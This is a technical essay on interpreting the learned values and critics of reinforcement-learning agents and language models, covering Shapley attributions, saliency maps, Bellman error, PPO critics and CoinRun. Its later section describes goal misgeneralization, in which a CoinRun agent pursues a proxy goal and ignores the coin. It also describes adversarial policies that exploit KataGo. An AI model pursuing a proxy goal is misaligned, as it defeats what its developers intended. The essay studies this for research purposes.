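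At the junction, the robot takes the better route, so the four situations are worth 4, 2, 3 and 1. If they are equally common, an observer who knows only that the ice is light would predict the average of 4 and 2. The other entries follow in the same way:

| Known inputs | Predicted return | Probability of taking the ramp | Return obtained today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice and parcel | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Ice only | 3 | 1 | 4 |
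| Parcel only | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Neither | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Share of the ice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of the parcel | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For example, the parcel's share of the prediction is ½(3.5 − 2.5) + ½(4 − 3) = 1. The parcel is twice as important as the ice for predicting the return, but it does not affect which route the robot chooses or how well the robot does by choosing that route.

Beechey and colleagues give a more extreme example from tic-tac-toe. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its expected return is zero in every position. In one position, the agent must block the opponent from completing a line. When shares are computed for the prediction, all nine squares get zero, because no square helps to predict a result that never varies. When they are computed for the outcome, the opponent's two squares get the largest shares, because an agent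 that couldn't see them might fail to block. The state value is exactly right but doesn't show why the agent blocked, whereas the agent's Q-values would, because every other move loses.

An input can even have opposite effects on the value estimate and the choice. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue has a positive share in both behavior and outcome because it makes the agent's next guess more likely and improves the agent's result. It has a negative share in the value prediction because it leaves two possible codes, while a different clue would have left only one.

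A positive share in the behavior doesn't prove that the policy uses an input. In another of the paper's examples, a car follows the arrows on road signs, which also show the distance to its destination. The car passes only two signs, one with a right arrow and 10 miles, the other with a left arrow and 2 miles. SVERL gives the arrow and the distance equal shares, although the car ignores the distance, because an observer on this route could predict the car's turn from either. Filling in the missing input at random, independently of the known one, would give the distance a share of zero, but it would mean asking what the car would do at signs that don't exist, such as a right arrow with 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues prefer SVERL's approach for this reason, and caution that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms. Filling in the input independently better shows what the car's policy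 uses in this example.

It is also easy to rationalize the share of a value estimate assigned to each input, even when that share is wrong. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* accidentally swapped the contributions of a taxi's x and y coordinates and still interpreted them. The researchers corrected the mistake in a later paper.

### Saliency maps as hypotheses

The number of input sets doubles with each added input, and a Minesweeper game with 16 squares was already close to the limit for exact calculation. For agents that play from images, researchers have mostly relied on saliency maps, and have often based untested explanations on them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents that cited saliency maps as evidence. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behavior, but only three came with further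 experimental evidence.

The researchers then tested three such explanations by changing the state of a game and letting the game redraw the screen, which avoids the impossible images that blurring creates. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a map had highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, which seemed to support a popular belief that agents learn to aim at such tunnels. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting grew stronger or weaker depending on where the tunnel was. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, they found no meaningful link between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, although nearby enemies had seemed more salient. Moving the enemies closer or farther away also made almost no difference.

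In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. The researchers tried freezing the score, counting it down, resetting it and replacing it with random numbers. The saliency hardly changed, but the agent's rewards changed by very different amounts depending on how the score was altered. The maps correctly indicated that the score mattered to this agent, but didn't show how.

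These experiments show that the saliency map was poor evidence that the Breakout agent aims at tunnels. They don't prove that the agent never does, because they measured saliency and not where the ball went. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and testing those hypotheses with other experiments.

### Misread obstacles and blinded agents in CoinRun

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) went further and edited the network to test the conclusions they had drawn from attribution. They studied an agent trained with PPO on CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. A single network outputs both the action probabilities and a value, which is roughly the probability of reaching the coin.

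Their method, integrated gradients, raises the activations of a hidden layer from zero to their actual levels and adds up the value's gradients along the way. This gives each activation a share of the value, and the shares add up to exactly the value minus its level at zero activation. The researchers then grouped the activations into features that mostly matched objects in the game. Coins usually raised the value ("good news") and buzzsaws lowered it ("bad news").

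The attributions explained two strange changes in the value. In one, the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In the other, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent, crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did.

The sign of an attribution can mislead. Suppose the end of a level always has a coin and a long wall, and the value estimate should rise by 2 points when they come into view. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The estimate would be the same, but in the second case the wall would appear to be a sign of lower reward.

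To test the buzzsaw feature, Hilton and colleagues edited the next layer's weights so that it ignored the feature. Across 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised the failures they caused from 0.16% to 4.69%. When the researchers instead made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed because of them in 32.20% of levels. The edited agent must therefore still have detected some buzzsaws, in ways the attributions had not identified.

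The edit is good evidence that the agent uses this feature to avoid buzzsaws, but not that it uses its value estimate, because the edited layer feeds both the policy and the value estimate. If the researchers had cut only the connection from the feature to the value estimate, the agent would have played exactly as before. The attributions to the value estimate were useful because the policy happened to depend on the same feature.

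The features were also much harder to interpret when training was less varied. An agent trained on 100 levels completed almost all of them but only 62% to 64% of new ones. Its value estimate rose smoothly during a level and depended on irrelevant background objects, apparently because the agent had memorized how much time was left. Such an estimate may predict reward well on familiar levels without depending on anything a person would call a reason.

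### Value neurons in language models

A language model trained without a critic has no value output to examine, but it may still represent how likely it is to succeed. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for such estimates in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. They call each number a neuron.

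They used a *probe*, a small separate network that reads one layer's hidden state and predicts whether the model's answer will be correct. They trained the probe the same way as a critic, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but kept the language model fixed. They then removed neurons from the probe's input, starting with those that had the smallest weights. The probe predicted about as well with fewer than 1% of the neurons left, and they named these *value neurons*.

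Before the model had written anything, the probe ranked a question the model would answer correctly above one it wouldn't only 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking by question length alone was right 62% of the time, so the probe may partly have been detecting easy questions. In a separate test at the end of the answer, the figure was mostly above 80%.

Xu and colleagues next set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero. The model had originally solved 75.2% of MATH500, a set of math problems. As controls, they zeroed random neurons and neurons selected by a probe for predicting the next token:

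| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Next-token neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |

Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 also lowered accuracy on two other reasoning tests, but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points. The damage was therefore not general, although small disruptions also have more chances to cause an error in a long derivation than in a short factual answer.

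These neurons clearly matter for math, but the model may not use them as a value. A delivery robot could follow the simple policy "take the ramp if the ice is light". Its network receives the ice and parcel readings but never computes a value. A probe could still predict its return perfectly from the two readings, because the return is 1, plus 2 if the parcel is urgent and plus 1 if the ice is light. The neurons that carry the readings would then count as value neurons. If an engineer disabled them, the robot couldn't tell when to avoid the ramp, and its returns would fall. The robot would show both of the effects that Xu and colleagues found, even though no value influences its choices.

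Similarly, value neurons might encode the difficulty of a problem or the state of the calculation so far. Both would help a probe predict success, and the model would need them for other purposes. A better test would raise or lower the represented value while leaving other information intact, then check whether the model's behavior changed to match, for instance whether it gave up on an approach after the value was lowered.

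Xu and colleagues motivate their search with the soft actor-critic formula that links an ideal policy to its values. They argue from this formula that a capable policy may encode value-related information, though they don't present the argument as a proof. However, under the same formula, adding 2 to every Q-value in a state, as an urgent parcel does, leaves the policy unchanged, so an ideal policy doesn't need to represent the state's value.

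Removing neurons can also mislead if the information they carry remains available to the model. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that deleting the single direction that a probe reads, a weighted combination of neurons, doesn't remove the information, so the model's performance afterwards can't show whether it needed that information. The paper's remedy is to train a new probe on the altered activations and see whether it can still make the prediction. When the researchers erased the whole subspace that carried the information, no linear probe could recover it, and the models turned out to depend on it. The same check would show whether zeroing value neurons removes the model's information about its chances of success.

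Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary. They note that probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons, and that some of the selected neurons may simply have unusually large activations. They also found that the value neurons of two models trained by reinforcement learning overlapped far more than chance with those of their shared base model. At least some of this information was therefore present before reinforcement learning, so it is less likely that training to pursue reward produced the neurons.

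The same study trained a second probe to predict how much each new paragraph changes the chance of a correct answer. Using this probe to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each step gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on MATH500 across three models, compared with 66.1% with random choice. In this combined system, the probe's scores cause the choice of paragraph, whether or not the language model uses the same information when it writes on its own.

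## Errors in learned values and what they do to an explanation

When the delivery robot chooses by comparing learned values, a wrong value for the ramp still explains its choice, even though it misjudges the ramp. An error makes the explanation less reliable when the value comes from a critic used only in training. Such a critic explains a choice only insofar as it reflects what the policy learned to prefer, and if it misjudges the ramp, it may also misrepresent those preferences.

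### Errors larger than the action gap

Many errors have no effect on what an agent does. Write e for the value error of each route. A robot that compares values takes the corridor by mistake when

e(corridor) − e(ramp) > Q(ramp) − Q(corridor) = 1

If the robot underrates the ramp, worth 4.0, by 0.6 and overrates the corridor, worth 3.0, by 0.6, its estimates are 3.4 and 3.6, and it wrongly chooses the corridor. The ranking stays correct as long as both errors are smaller than half the action gap, which is 0.5 here.

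In long tasks, the gap between the values of two actions is often tiny compared with the values themselves. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step indefinitely and γ is 0.99, so that its state has a value of 100. Wasting one step loses 1 point, so that action has a value of 99. A critic could be within 1% of the true value for both actions and still rate the wasted step higher.

Errors also make wrong choices look justified. Suppose the robot's estimates for the two routes are right on average, but each has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The robot then prefers the corridor about 24% of the time. In those cases its estimates average 3.9 for the corridor and 3.1 for the ramp, so an explanation given to a visitor would show the worse route ahead by 0.8 on average. Halving the noise reduces wrong choices to about 8%.

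### Small Bellman errors and large value errors

The true value of an action is rarely available outside a simulator, so engineers often check whether a critic's estimates agree with one another instead. The *Bellman error* is the amount by which the two sides of the Bellman equation differ:

ε(s,a) = Q(s,a) − E[ r + γ Q(s′,a′) ]

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show why a small Bellman error is poor evidence of accuracy. Let Δ be the value error. Because the true values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, they drop out, leaving

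ε(s,a) = Δ(s,a) − γ E[ Δ(s′,a′) ]

If the errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation have the same sign, they mostly cancel. When every Bellman error equals the same number d, every value is off by d/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, a Bellman error of 0.1 per step, which might look negligible, means that every value is off by 10. With the robot's γ of 0.5, every value would be off by only 0.2.

Bellman error depends on the pattern of a critic's value errors as well as their size. At γ = 0.99, a critic whose values are 1 too high in every state has a Bellman error of 0.01, while one whose values are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low has an average Bellman error of 1. At the same γ, an average Bellman error of 1 can occur with an average value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

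Missing data can hide an error completely. The earlier critic, for example, gave the far end of the corridor a value of 12 instead of 8, and therefore gave the corridor 5 instead of 3. If the log records the robot entering the corridor but nothing about what happens at the far end, these two estimates are consistent with each other, and the Bellman error over the log is zero.

Fujimoto and colleagues measured both quantities in simulated robots. They kept a trained agent fixed and used two methods to learn its values from recorded data. *Bellman residual minimization* reduces the Bellman error directly and can do so by changing the estimates on either side of the equation. *Fitted Q-evaluation* holds the right-hand side still while it adjusts the left, then updates the right-hand side and repeats. These were the results for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with value errors as a percentage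 of the average true value:

| Noise in the recorded behavior | Residual minimization: squared Bellman error | Value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 3% | 38.96 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 36% | 1,375.71 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 50% | 144.04 | 25% |

The least accurate value function in the table has the lowest Bellman error, so a low Bellman error doesn't show that a value quoted in an explanation is right. A Monte Carlo estimate is a much better check where one is possible. Bellman errors are still of some use, because they correlated strongly with value errors among functions trained by the same method when the data came from the agent's own behavior.

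### Why the chosen action's value is usually too high

An agent that picks the largest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too large. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54.

This affects explanations because they report the estimated value of the action the agent chose. In the noisy junction example, the higher estimate averages 4.20, while the route the robot takes is worth 3.76 on average. The robot's explanations would overstate the value of its choices by an average of 0.44, even though neither estimate is biased.

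Q-learning's training targets use the highest estimate in the next state, so they carry the same bias, which can grow large over a long horizon. If the noise in the ten-action example never averaged out, the average error b would settle where b = γ(b + 1.54), which gives 1.54 when γ is 0.5 and about 152 when γ is 0.99. This is an extreme case, because real training averages out some of the noise.

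Overrating every action equally changes only the quoted values, but unequal noise can also change the agent's choices. Soft actor-critic takes the lower of two critics' estimates to counter overrating, but this can overcorrect. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the lower estimate is 0.56 too low on average, and the correction grows with the noise. If the robot has rarely tried the ramp, its estimates might have a standard deviation of 3 there and 0.5 in the familiar corridor. The lower estimates would then average 2.3 for the ramp and 2.7 for the corridor, and training would push the policy toward the corridor. A reader might take this as evidence that the ramp is bad, when it mostly reflects how rarely the robot has tried it.

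### Errors that cancel in the total

Reward decomposition adds another way to be wrong. Suppose the robot's estimates for the corridor are exact, but its estimates for the ramp contain two opposite errors:

| Type | Ramp, true | Ramp, learned | Advantage over corridor, true | Advantage over corridor, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 8 | 5.5 | +3 | +0.5 |
| Damage | −3 | −0.5 | −3 | −0.5 |
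| Energy | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | +1 | +1 |

The learned values give exactly the right total and the right choice. Under the true values, faster delivery and lower energy use together outweigh a serious risk of damage. Under the learned values, damage is a minor concern, and the energy saving alone outweighs it because 1 is greater than 0.5. A hospital manager who read this explanation would see little reason to salt the ramp.

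The explanation is still faithful if the robot chooses by adding up these parts. Checking the total against Monte Carlo returns would not reveal the problem, so an evaluator has to record each type of reward separately during the simulated trips and compare the parts one by one.

The hidden errors start to matter when priorities change. If repairs become twice as expensive, the ramp's true value falls to 8 − 6 − 1 = 1, and the robot should switch to the corridor, which is still worth 3. An engineer who doubled the learned damage values would get 5.5 − 1 − 1 = 3.5 for the ramp, and the robot would keep climbing it.

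### KataGo's confidence in lost positions

KataGo, an open-source Go program that searches with a value network much as AlphaZero does, made errors of this kind in real games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first posted in 2022, describes opponents trained to exploit KataGo. They won more than 97% of their games against it at superhuman settings, although they play ordinary Go badly. Their most effective strategy was to let KataGo form a large ring of connected stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed close to 100% until shortly before the capture.

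KataGo's search uses these estimates, so they help to explain why it failed to defend the ring. The estimate was badly wrong about the position, but "It played elsewhere because it rated the position as won" is still a good explanation of the blunder, and the developers can use it to work out where to look.

How wrong KataGo's estimate was depends on the opponent. KataGo learned its values by playing against itself, and a copy with the same blind spot might not have found the capture. The estimate could therefore have been roughly right for self-play but wrong for this game. A Monte Carlo test with KataGo playing both sides might have confirmed the estimate, so testing a value in a game requires opponents like the ones the agent will meet.

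### Critics that fit their targets but miss the returns

KataGo and the comparing robot use their values when they act, whereas agents trained with PPO do not use the critic to act, so the critic's accuracy affects whether it is worth reading at all. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined the value networks of agents trained with PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, on simulated walking and hopping tasks. On new data from Walker2d, a two-legged walker, the networks' predictions were close to their training targets but missed the true returns by about 50%.

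The two results are compatible because the target is the critic's own previous estimate plus an estimated advantage, which also depends on the critic. A network can match this target closely while both move away from the agent's actual return. The networks' errors in predicting returns were small on their training data, so part of the problem was that they did not generalize. An explanation usually concerns a new situation, where the larger error applies.

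These critics were still very useful. Agents trained without one as a baseline earned almost ten times less reward. A baseline doesn't change the expected update, so the critics must have helped mainly by reducing noise. They didn't do this especially well, because the updates became much less noisy when Ilyas and colleagues replaced the critic with a value function fitted to five million samples from the current policy. An agent's good performance is therefore weak evidence that its critic forecasts well.

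### Language-model critics and the choice of the next step

Language models make it easier to measure a critic's errors, because an evaluator can have the model continue from any partial answer. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the value of a partial answer is the model's chance of finishing correctly. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) estimated this chance from 256 continuations at each reasoning step, which gives a standard error of at most 0.03. They used these estimates to check the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model that PPO was training on competition math problems.

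Kazemnejad and colleagues gave the critic five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether it scored the best one highest. For most of training, it did little better than guessing. Its predictions were also less accurate later in an answer. They suspect that the opening steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory there, while later steps are more varied.

The critic scored well on the usual measure, *explained variance*, which is the share of the variation in true values that its predictions account for. It was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks. But a critic can score this well without distinguishing between partial answers to the same problem. Suppose an easy problem has one partial answer with a 95% chance of success and another with 65%, while a hard problem has partial answers with chances of 35% and 5%. A critic that outputs 0.8 for anything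 on the easy problem and 0.2 for anything on the hard one has an explained variance of 0.8, even though its outputs don't show which partial answer is better on either problem.

Even if most steps barely change the chance of success, that can't fully explain the critic's poor accuracy at identifying the best one. When Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with averages of nine continuations per step, these rough estimates identified the best step with high accuracy. Using them, a smaller model matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth as many updates, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so in about a third as many.

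Even an accurate value doesn't show whether a step is good reasoning. In one example, the model had to write a sum as a single fraction. Two consecutive steps changed its estimated chance of success by −0.3 and +0.4, although neither contained a mistake or an important idea. Some of this may be sampling noise. A correct way of writing the sum may also have made a later mistake more likely, in which case the drop in estimated value would be accurate.

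### Why critics stay flat within an answer

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models and calls it *value flattening*. The true chance of success often rose or fell sharply from one part of an answer to the next, while the critic's estimate hardly changed. During training, the critic became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and its estimates varied less within each answer. *Hista and Numca* (2026), which compares critics with large Monte Carlo samples, also reports that PPO critics regularly degrade into a simplistic baseline.

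Part of the cause lies in the training loss. With a single reward R at the end of an answer and no discounting, the critic gets the same target R at every position. If its predictions are v₁ to v_T, with average v̄, the squared error splits into two parts:

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term penalizes any variation within the answer. Suppose a correct answer starts badly and recovers, with true values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Predicting these values exactly gives a loss of 0.31, while predicting 0.5 throughout gives 0.25.

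If training sampled many continuations from each partial answer, the outcomes would average to the true values, and predicting those would give the lowest loss, so the penalty doesn't make flat predictions the best ones overall. But a long partial answer usually occurs only once, so the critic has to learn whether its value is 0.2 or 0.8 by comparing that partial answer with others. Neighboring positions make this harder because they share nearly all their text and push the critic's weights in nearly the same direction.

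Li and colleagues tested this account by applying the critic's loss at only three well-separated positions per answer. The critic's squared error fell by 36% at a point 30% of the way through an answer, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%. This supports the account, though most of the error remained. In a maze game, estimates also became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew, so the problem isn't limited to language.

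### What slightly better tracking implies

A reader using a critic to explain an answer would look for places where its estimate rises or falls. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether those changes go in the right direction by comparing a PPO critic with Monte Carlo estimates at nine points in each answer, using 128 continuations per point. Between the first and last checkpoints they evaluated, the share of changes with the correct sign fell from 50.34% to 45.91%. When one answer wrongly stated that an equation had only one solution, the answer's chance of success fell by 0.992 but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036, so a reader looking for drops in the estimate would have missed the mistake.

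Their remedy, also called TPPO, changes what the critic outputs. Under a fixed policy, the odds of success change with each new token by a simple ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(token | success) / P(token | failure)

If a token is twice as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, it doubles the odds of success, so a 50% chance becomes 67%. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the TPPO critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability. The critic learns only from final outcomes, and Wang and colleagues caution that its numbers, which look like explanations of individual tokens, need not match the true ratios.

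The researchers trained each critic on answers from the same frozen language model to make the comparison fair. The standard critic got the direction of change right 50.51% of the time, or 50.70% with TPPO's loss function, and the new critic 52.71% of the time. Some of the Monte Carlo changes are noise, so even a perfect critic would score below 100%. But when the researchers kept only changes larger than one standard error, the new critic still reached only 53.94%.

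Training improved much more than one might expect from these figures. Average accuracy on seven math benchmarks was 34.6% with PPO and 41.6% with TPPO for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 37.5% with PPO and 45.9% with TPPO for an 8-billion-parameter model.

One likely reason is that training didn't depend directly on the direction of change. In the main experiments λ was 1, so the advantage at each position was the final reward minus the critic's estimate there. A critic can make this difference more accurate by estimating the general level correctly, even if it is often wrong about the effect of a particular step. The new critic's estimates were closer to the Monte Carlo values at every position tested.

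Training also averages over many answers. If 1,000 independent judgments are each right 52.71% of the time, their majority is right about 95% of the time. This may help explain why TPPO also beat PPO in a version with λ set to 0, where the advantage is the change in the estimate over a segment of the answer. But someone who wants to know why one answer went wrong has only that answer to look at, and a signal that is right about 53% of the time is nearly useless for that purpose.

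In the same paper, the signs of TPPO's advantages at the last four checkpoints agreed with a Monte Carlo reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. This gain is little evidence that TPPO's critic can distinguish good steps from bad ones. The reward is either 0 or 1, so any critic whose output stays strictly between the two produces a positive advantage for every correct answer and a negative one for every wrong answer. A critic that always output 0.5 would score exactly as well as TPPO's on the same answers.

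### Critics that reason before they score

Better critics are possible. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that estimating a value in a single pass through a network may be too hard, because working out whether a partial solution will succeed can take many steps of computation. They found that standard critics had similar errors across sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Their alternative, GenAC, is a language model that writes an analysis of the partial solution and then scores it from 0 to 10, and its accuracy improved with size.

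They asked both types of critic to pick the best of several next segments:

| Candidates | Guessing | Standard critic | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Here even the standard critic did clearly better than guessing, unlike the one in the VinePPO experiments, probably because Shan and colleagues first trained both critics on a frozen policy, so the critics' targets didn't shift. GenAC did substantially better than the standard critic, but with eight candidates it still picked the wrong one two times in three.

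The experiments also show that judging a solution is different from estimating its value. GPT-5 was much stronger than the model it was assessing and was told that model's size and average success rate. Yet when prompted for values, it had a squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained GenAC critic. The value depends both on whether a step is correct and on whether this particular model will manage the remaining steps.

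GenAC's written analyses can help a reader find what went wrong in an answer. In one case, the critic gave a correct partial solution a score equivalent to 0.6, then lowered it to 0.1 after the language model dismissed a valid solution, and its analysis identified the error. The analysis doesn't explain why the model dismissed the solution, because the model wrote its answer without access to the critic. It also might not faithfully describe how the critic arrived at 0.1.

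GenAC raised average accuracy on six math benchmarks from 50.4% with a standard critic to 51.9%, and it used about 2.1 times as much computation per training iteration.

### Relying more on the critic

The parameter λ sets how heavily training relies on the critic, and so how much the critic's errors explain about the trained policy. *Le Critique* (2026) advises against settings below 1 for language models in general, because they introduce bias. If training follows that advice, the policy probably does not share a given mistake in the critic's values.

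*Trust the Critic More* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its method, AC2, trains a language model with λ set to 0 and therefore needs an accurate critic. If a model trained this way learned an undesirable behavior, an error in the critic would be a more likely cause.

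## When the critic and the policy disagree

Sometimes a critic rates one action above another and the policy takes the lower-rated one. An explanation based on the critic is then a reason against what the agent did. A mismatch can also arise in an agent that chooses actions by comparing their values, because those values may describe an earlier or more random version of the agent than the current one.

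### The CoinRun agent at the wall

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, where the player starts at the left of each level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train an agent on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, the only reward, and ended the episode. The actor and the critic were separate outputs of a largely shared network.

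The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. To test whether the coin affected the critic's output, they compared that output for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Coins usually did raise the value in the CoinRun agent that Hilton and colleagues studied, but the coin was in its usual place on those levels.

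When the agent ran to the end of the level, it could have been heading for the wall or only moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But in a typical episode, the critic's value peaked when the agent was just left of the wall.

The one-step advantage shows what a policy that followed this critic would have done:

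A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

There is no reward at the wall, so r is 0, and γ was 0.999. Suppose, for illustration, that the critic's value is 9 just before the wall and 6 beyond it:

| Move | Calculation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Go through the wall | 0.999 × 6 − 9 | −3.01 |
| Stay beside the wall | 0.999 × 9 − 9 | −0.01 |
| Turn back after going through | 0.999 × 9 − 6 | +2.99 |

Such a policy would stay beside the wall, or return to it after overshooting. Training used a λ of 0.95, so the advantage estimates also included later steps. Those steps would not make up for the drop unless the value rose again farther to the right.

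The agent kept going because a PPO policy doesn't consult the critic when it acts. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier post about the project, notes that the policy can therefore choose actions that the critic rates as worse. If the researchers had frozen the critic and resumed training with the permeable wall, the negative advantages would gradually have discouraged the agent from going through it.

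The explanation "It went through the wall because it expected more reward on the other side" would therefore be wrong about both the critic's estimate and the cause of the action. The critic may still have helped create the habit of moving right. In training, the value was highest at the end of the level, so moving right would usually have had a positive advantage.

### Two goals or two ways of generalizing

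Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor learned the goal of moving right and the critic learned the goal of moving to the wall. Both are proxy goals, which coincide with the intended goal during training. They attribute the difference to *inductive biases*, the tendencies that lead a network to learn one pattern rather than another when both fit its training data.

The critic predicts reward and doesn't choose anything, so "goal" is a misleading word for what it learned. Its high value beside the wall was accurate in training, when the coin was always there. Every successful episode ended at the coin, so the agent had no experience of the area beyond the wall, and both the policy and the critic were extrapolating when the agent went through.

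The policy and the critic also had different tasks. The policy had to choose a move, and moving right was nearly always a good choice, so it could succeed while making little use of the wall. The critic had to predict the return, which, with γ so close to 1, depends mostly on whether the agent will survive to reach the coin. The wall is a sign that the danger is nearly over. Two outputs trained on the same experience for different tasks can diverge in a new situation even if neither represents a goal.

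The case for saying that the policy had a goal is better, because it avoided obstacles to reach the end of unfamiliar levels. But a habit of pressing right would also have carried it through the wall. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether a goal predicts an agent's path better than a simple rule linking what it sees to what it does. They ran the test only in a small grid world and acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, jbkjr and Langosco use a looser definition, in which an agent's objective is whatever it appears to be optimizing.

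A more informative experiment would put a dead end on the right and a detour around it that starts to the left. An agent that took the detour would be doing more than habitually pressing right. Until someone runs such an experiment, "two ways of generalizing" is the safer description, because it explains the result with fewer assumptions. It also fits another finding in the paper, that agents missed the coin much less often when just 2% of their training levels had randomly placed coins. What the agent learned evidently depended heavily on the lack of such levels in its training data.

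No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the wall test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up, but it tests policies rather than critics. It proves that training for the highest average return can produce a policy that pursues a proxy goal if levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare enough. Training was more robust when the researchers kept selecting levels where the agent fell far short of the best possible return.

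### Penalties for attacks the agent never makes

A learned value can also fail to match an agent's behavior in familiar situations. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, an agent had to attack one of four quadrants of the map at every decision, and it chose the attack with the highest total value. Once trained, it seemed to avoid hitting friendly units whenever it could, but the bars that displayed its values often showed heavy penalties for friendly damage even when it was about to attack an enemy. The agent was "paranoid" because SARSA had learned the value of a policy that was still exploring.

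During training, the agent chose a random target with probability ε, which fell from 0.9 to 0.1 over 30,000 games. Exploration then stopped, but the values still reflected the reward lost to random attacks on friendly units.

A small example shows how large this cost can be. Suppose one of the four targets on every map is friendly and hitting it costs 100 points. A random choice hits it one time in four, so the exploring agent loses an average of 100 × ε/4 points per decision. The study used a γ of 0.9. If the game continues indefinitely, the decisions after the current one have a total weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. When the agent attacks an enemy, the friendly-damage part of the value is therefore

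−100 × (ε/4) × 9 = −225ε

This is −202.5 when ε is 0.9 and −22.5 when ε is 0.1. For the trained agent, which no longer explores, the correct figure is 0.

Adding −22.5 to the value of every attack on an enemy doesn't change which one the agent chooses. But an attack that ends the game avoids the later decisions and their imaginary penalties. Suppose one attack leaves the agent alive and is truly worth 40 points, while another gets it destroyed and is worth 30. The learned values are 40 − 22.5 = 17.5 and 30, so the agent chooses to be destroyed. The researchers define the agent's paranoia similarly, as being too wary of extending its life because it expected penalties it should not have expected.

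Unlike the CoinRun critic's values, these values determined the agent's actions. The bars therefore explain its choices faithfully, including any bad ones caused by the imaginary penalties, but a viewer who read them as a forecast would wrongly expect the agent to attack friendly units later.

Some of the predicted penalty may have been justified. The agent had to attack something, so a map with four friendly targets would have forced it to hit one, and one participant suggested that the agent was afraid of this. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed the paranoia, and all eight had seen the bars. An evaluator could separate the real risk from the effect of exploration by running the trained agent with exploration switched off and counting the penalties it incurs.

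### Which of the two is mistaken

When a critic and a policy disagree, either may be right. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program modeled on AlphaZero. They collected 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer of the network solved but the final policy got wrong. In 97.0% of them, the network rated its winning chances higher after the correct move than after the move its policy preferred.

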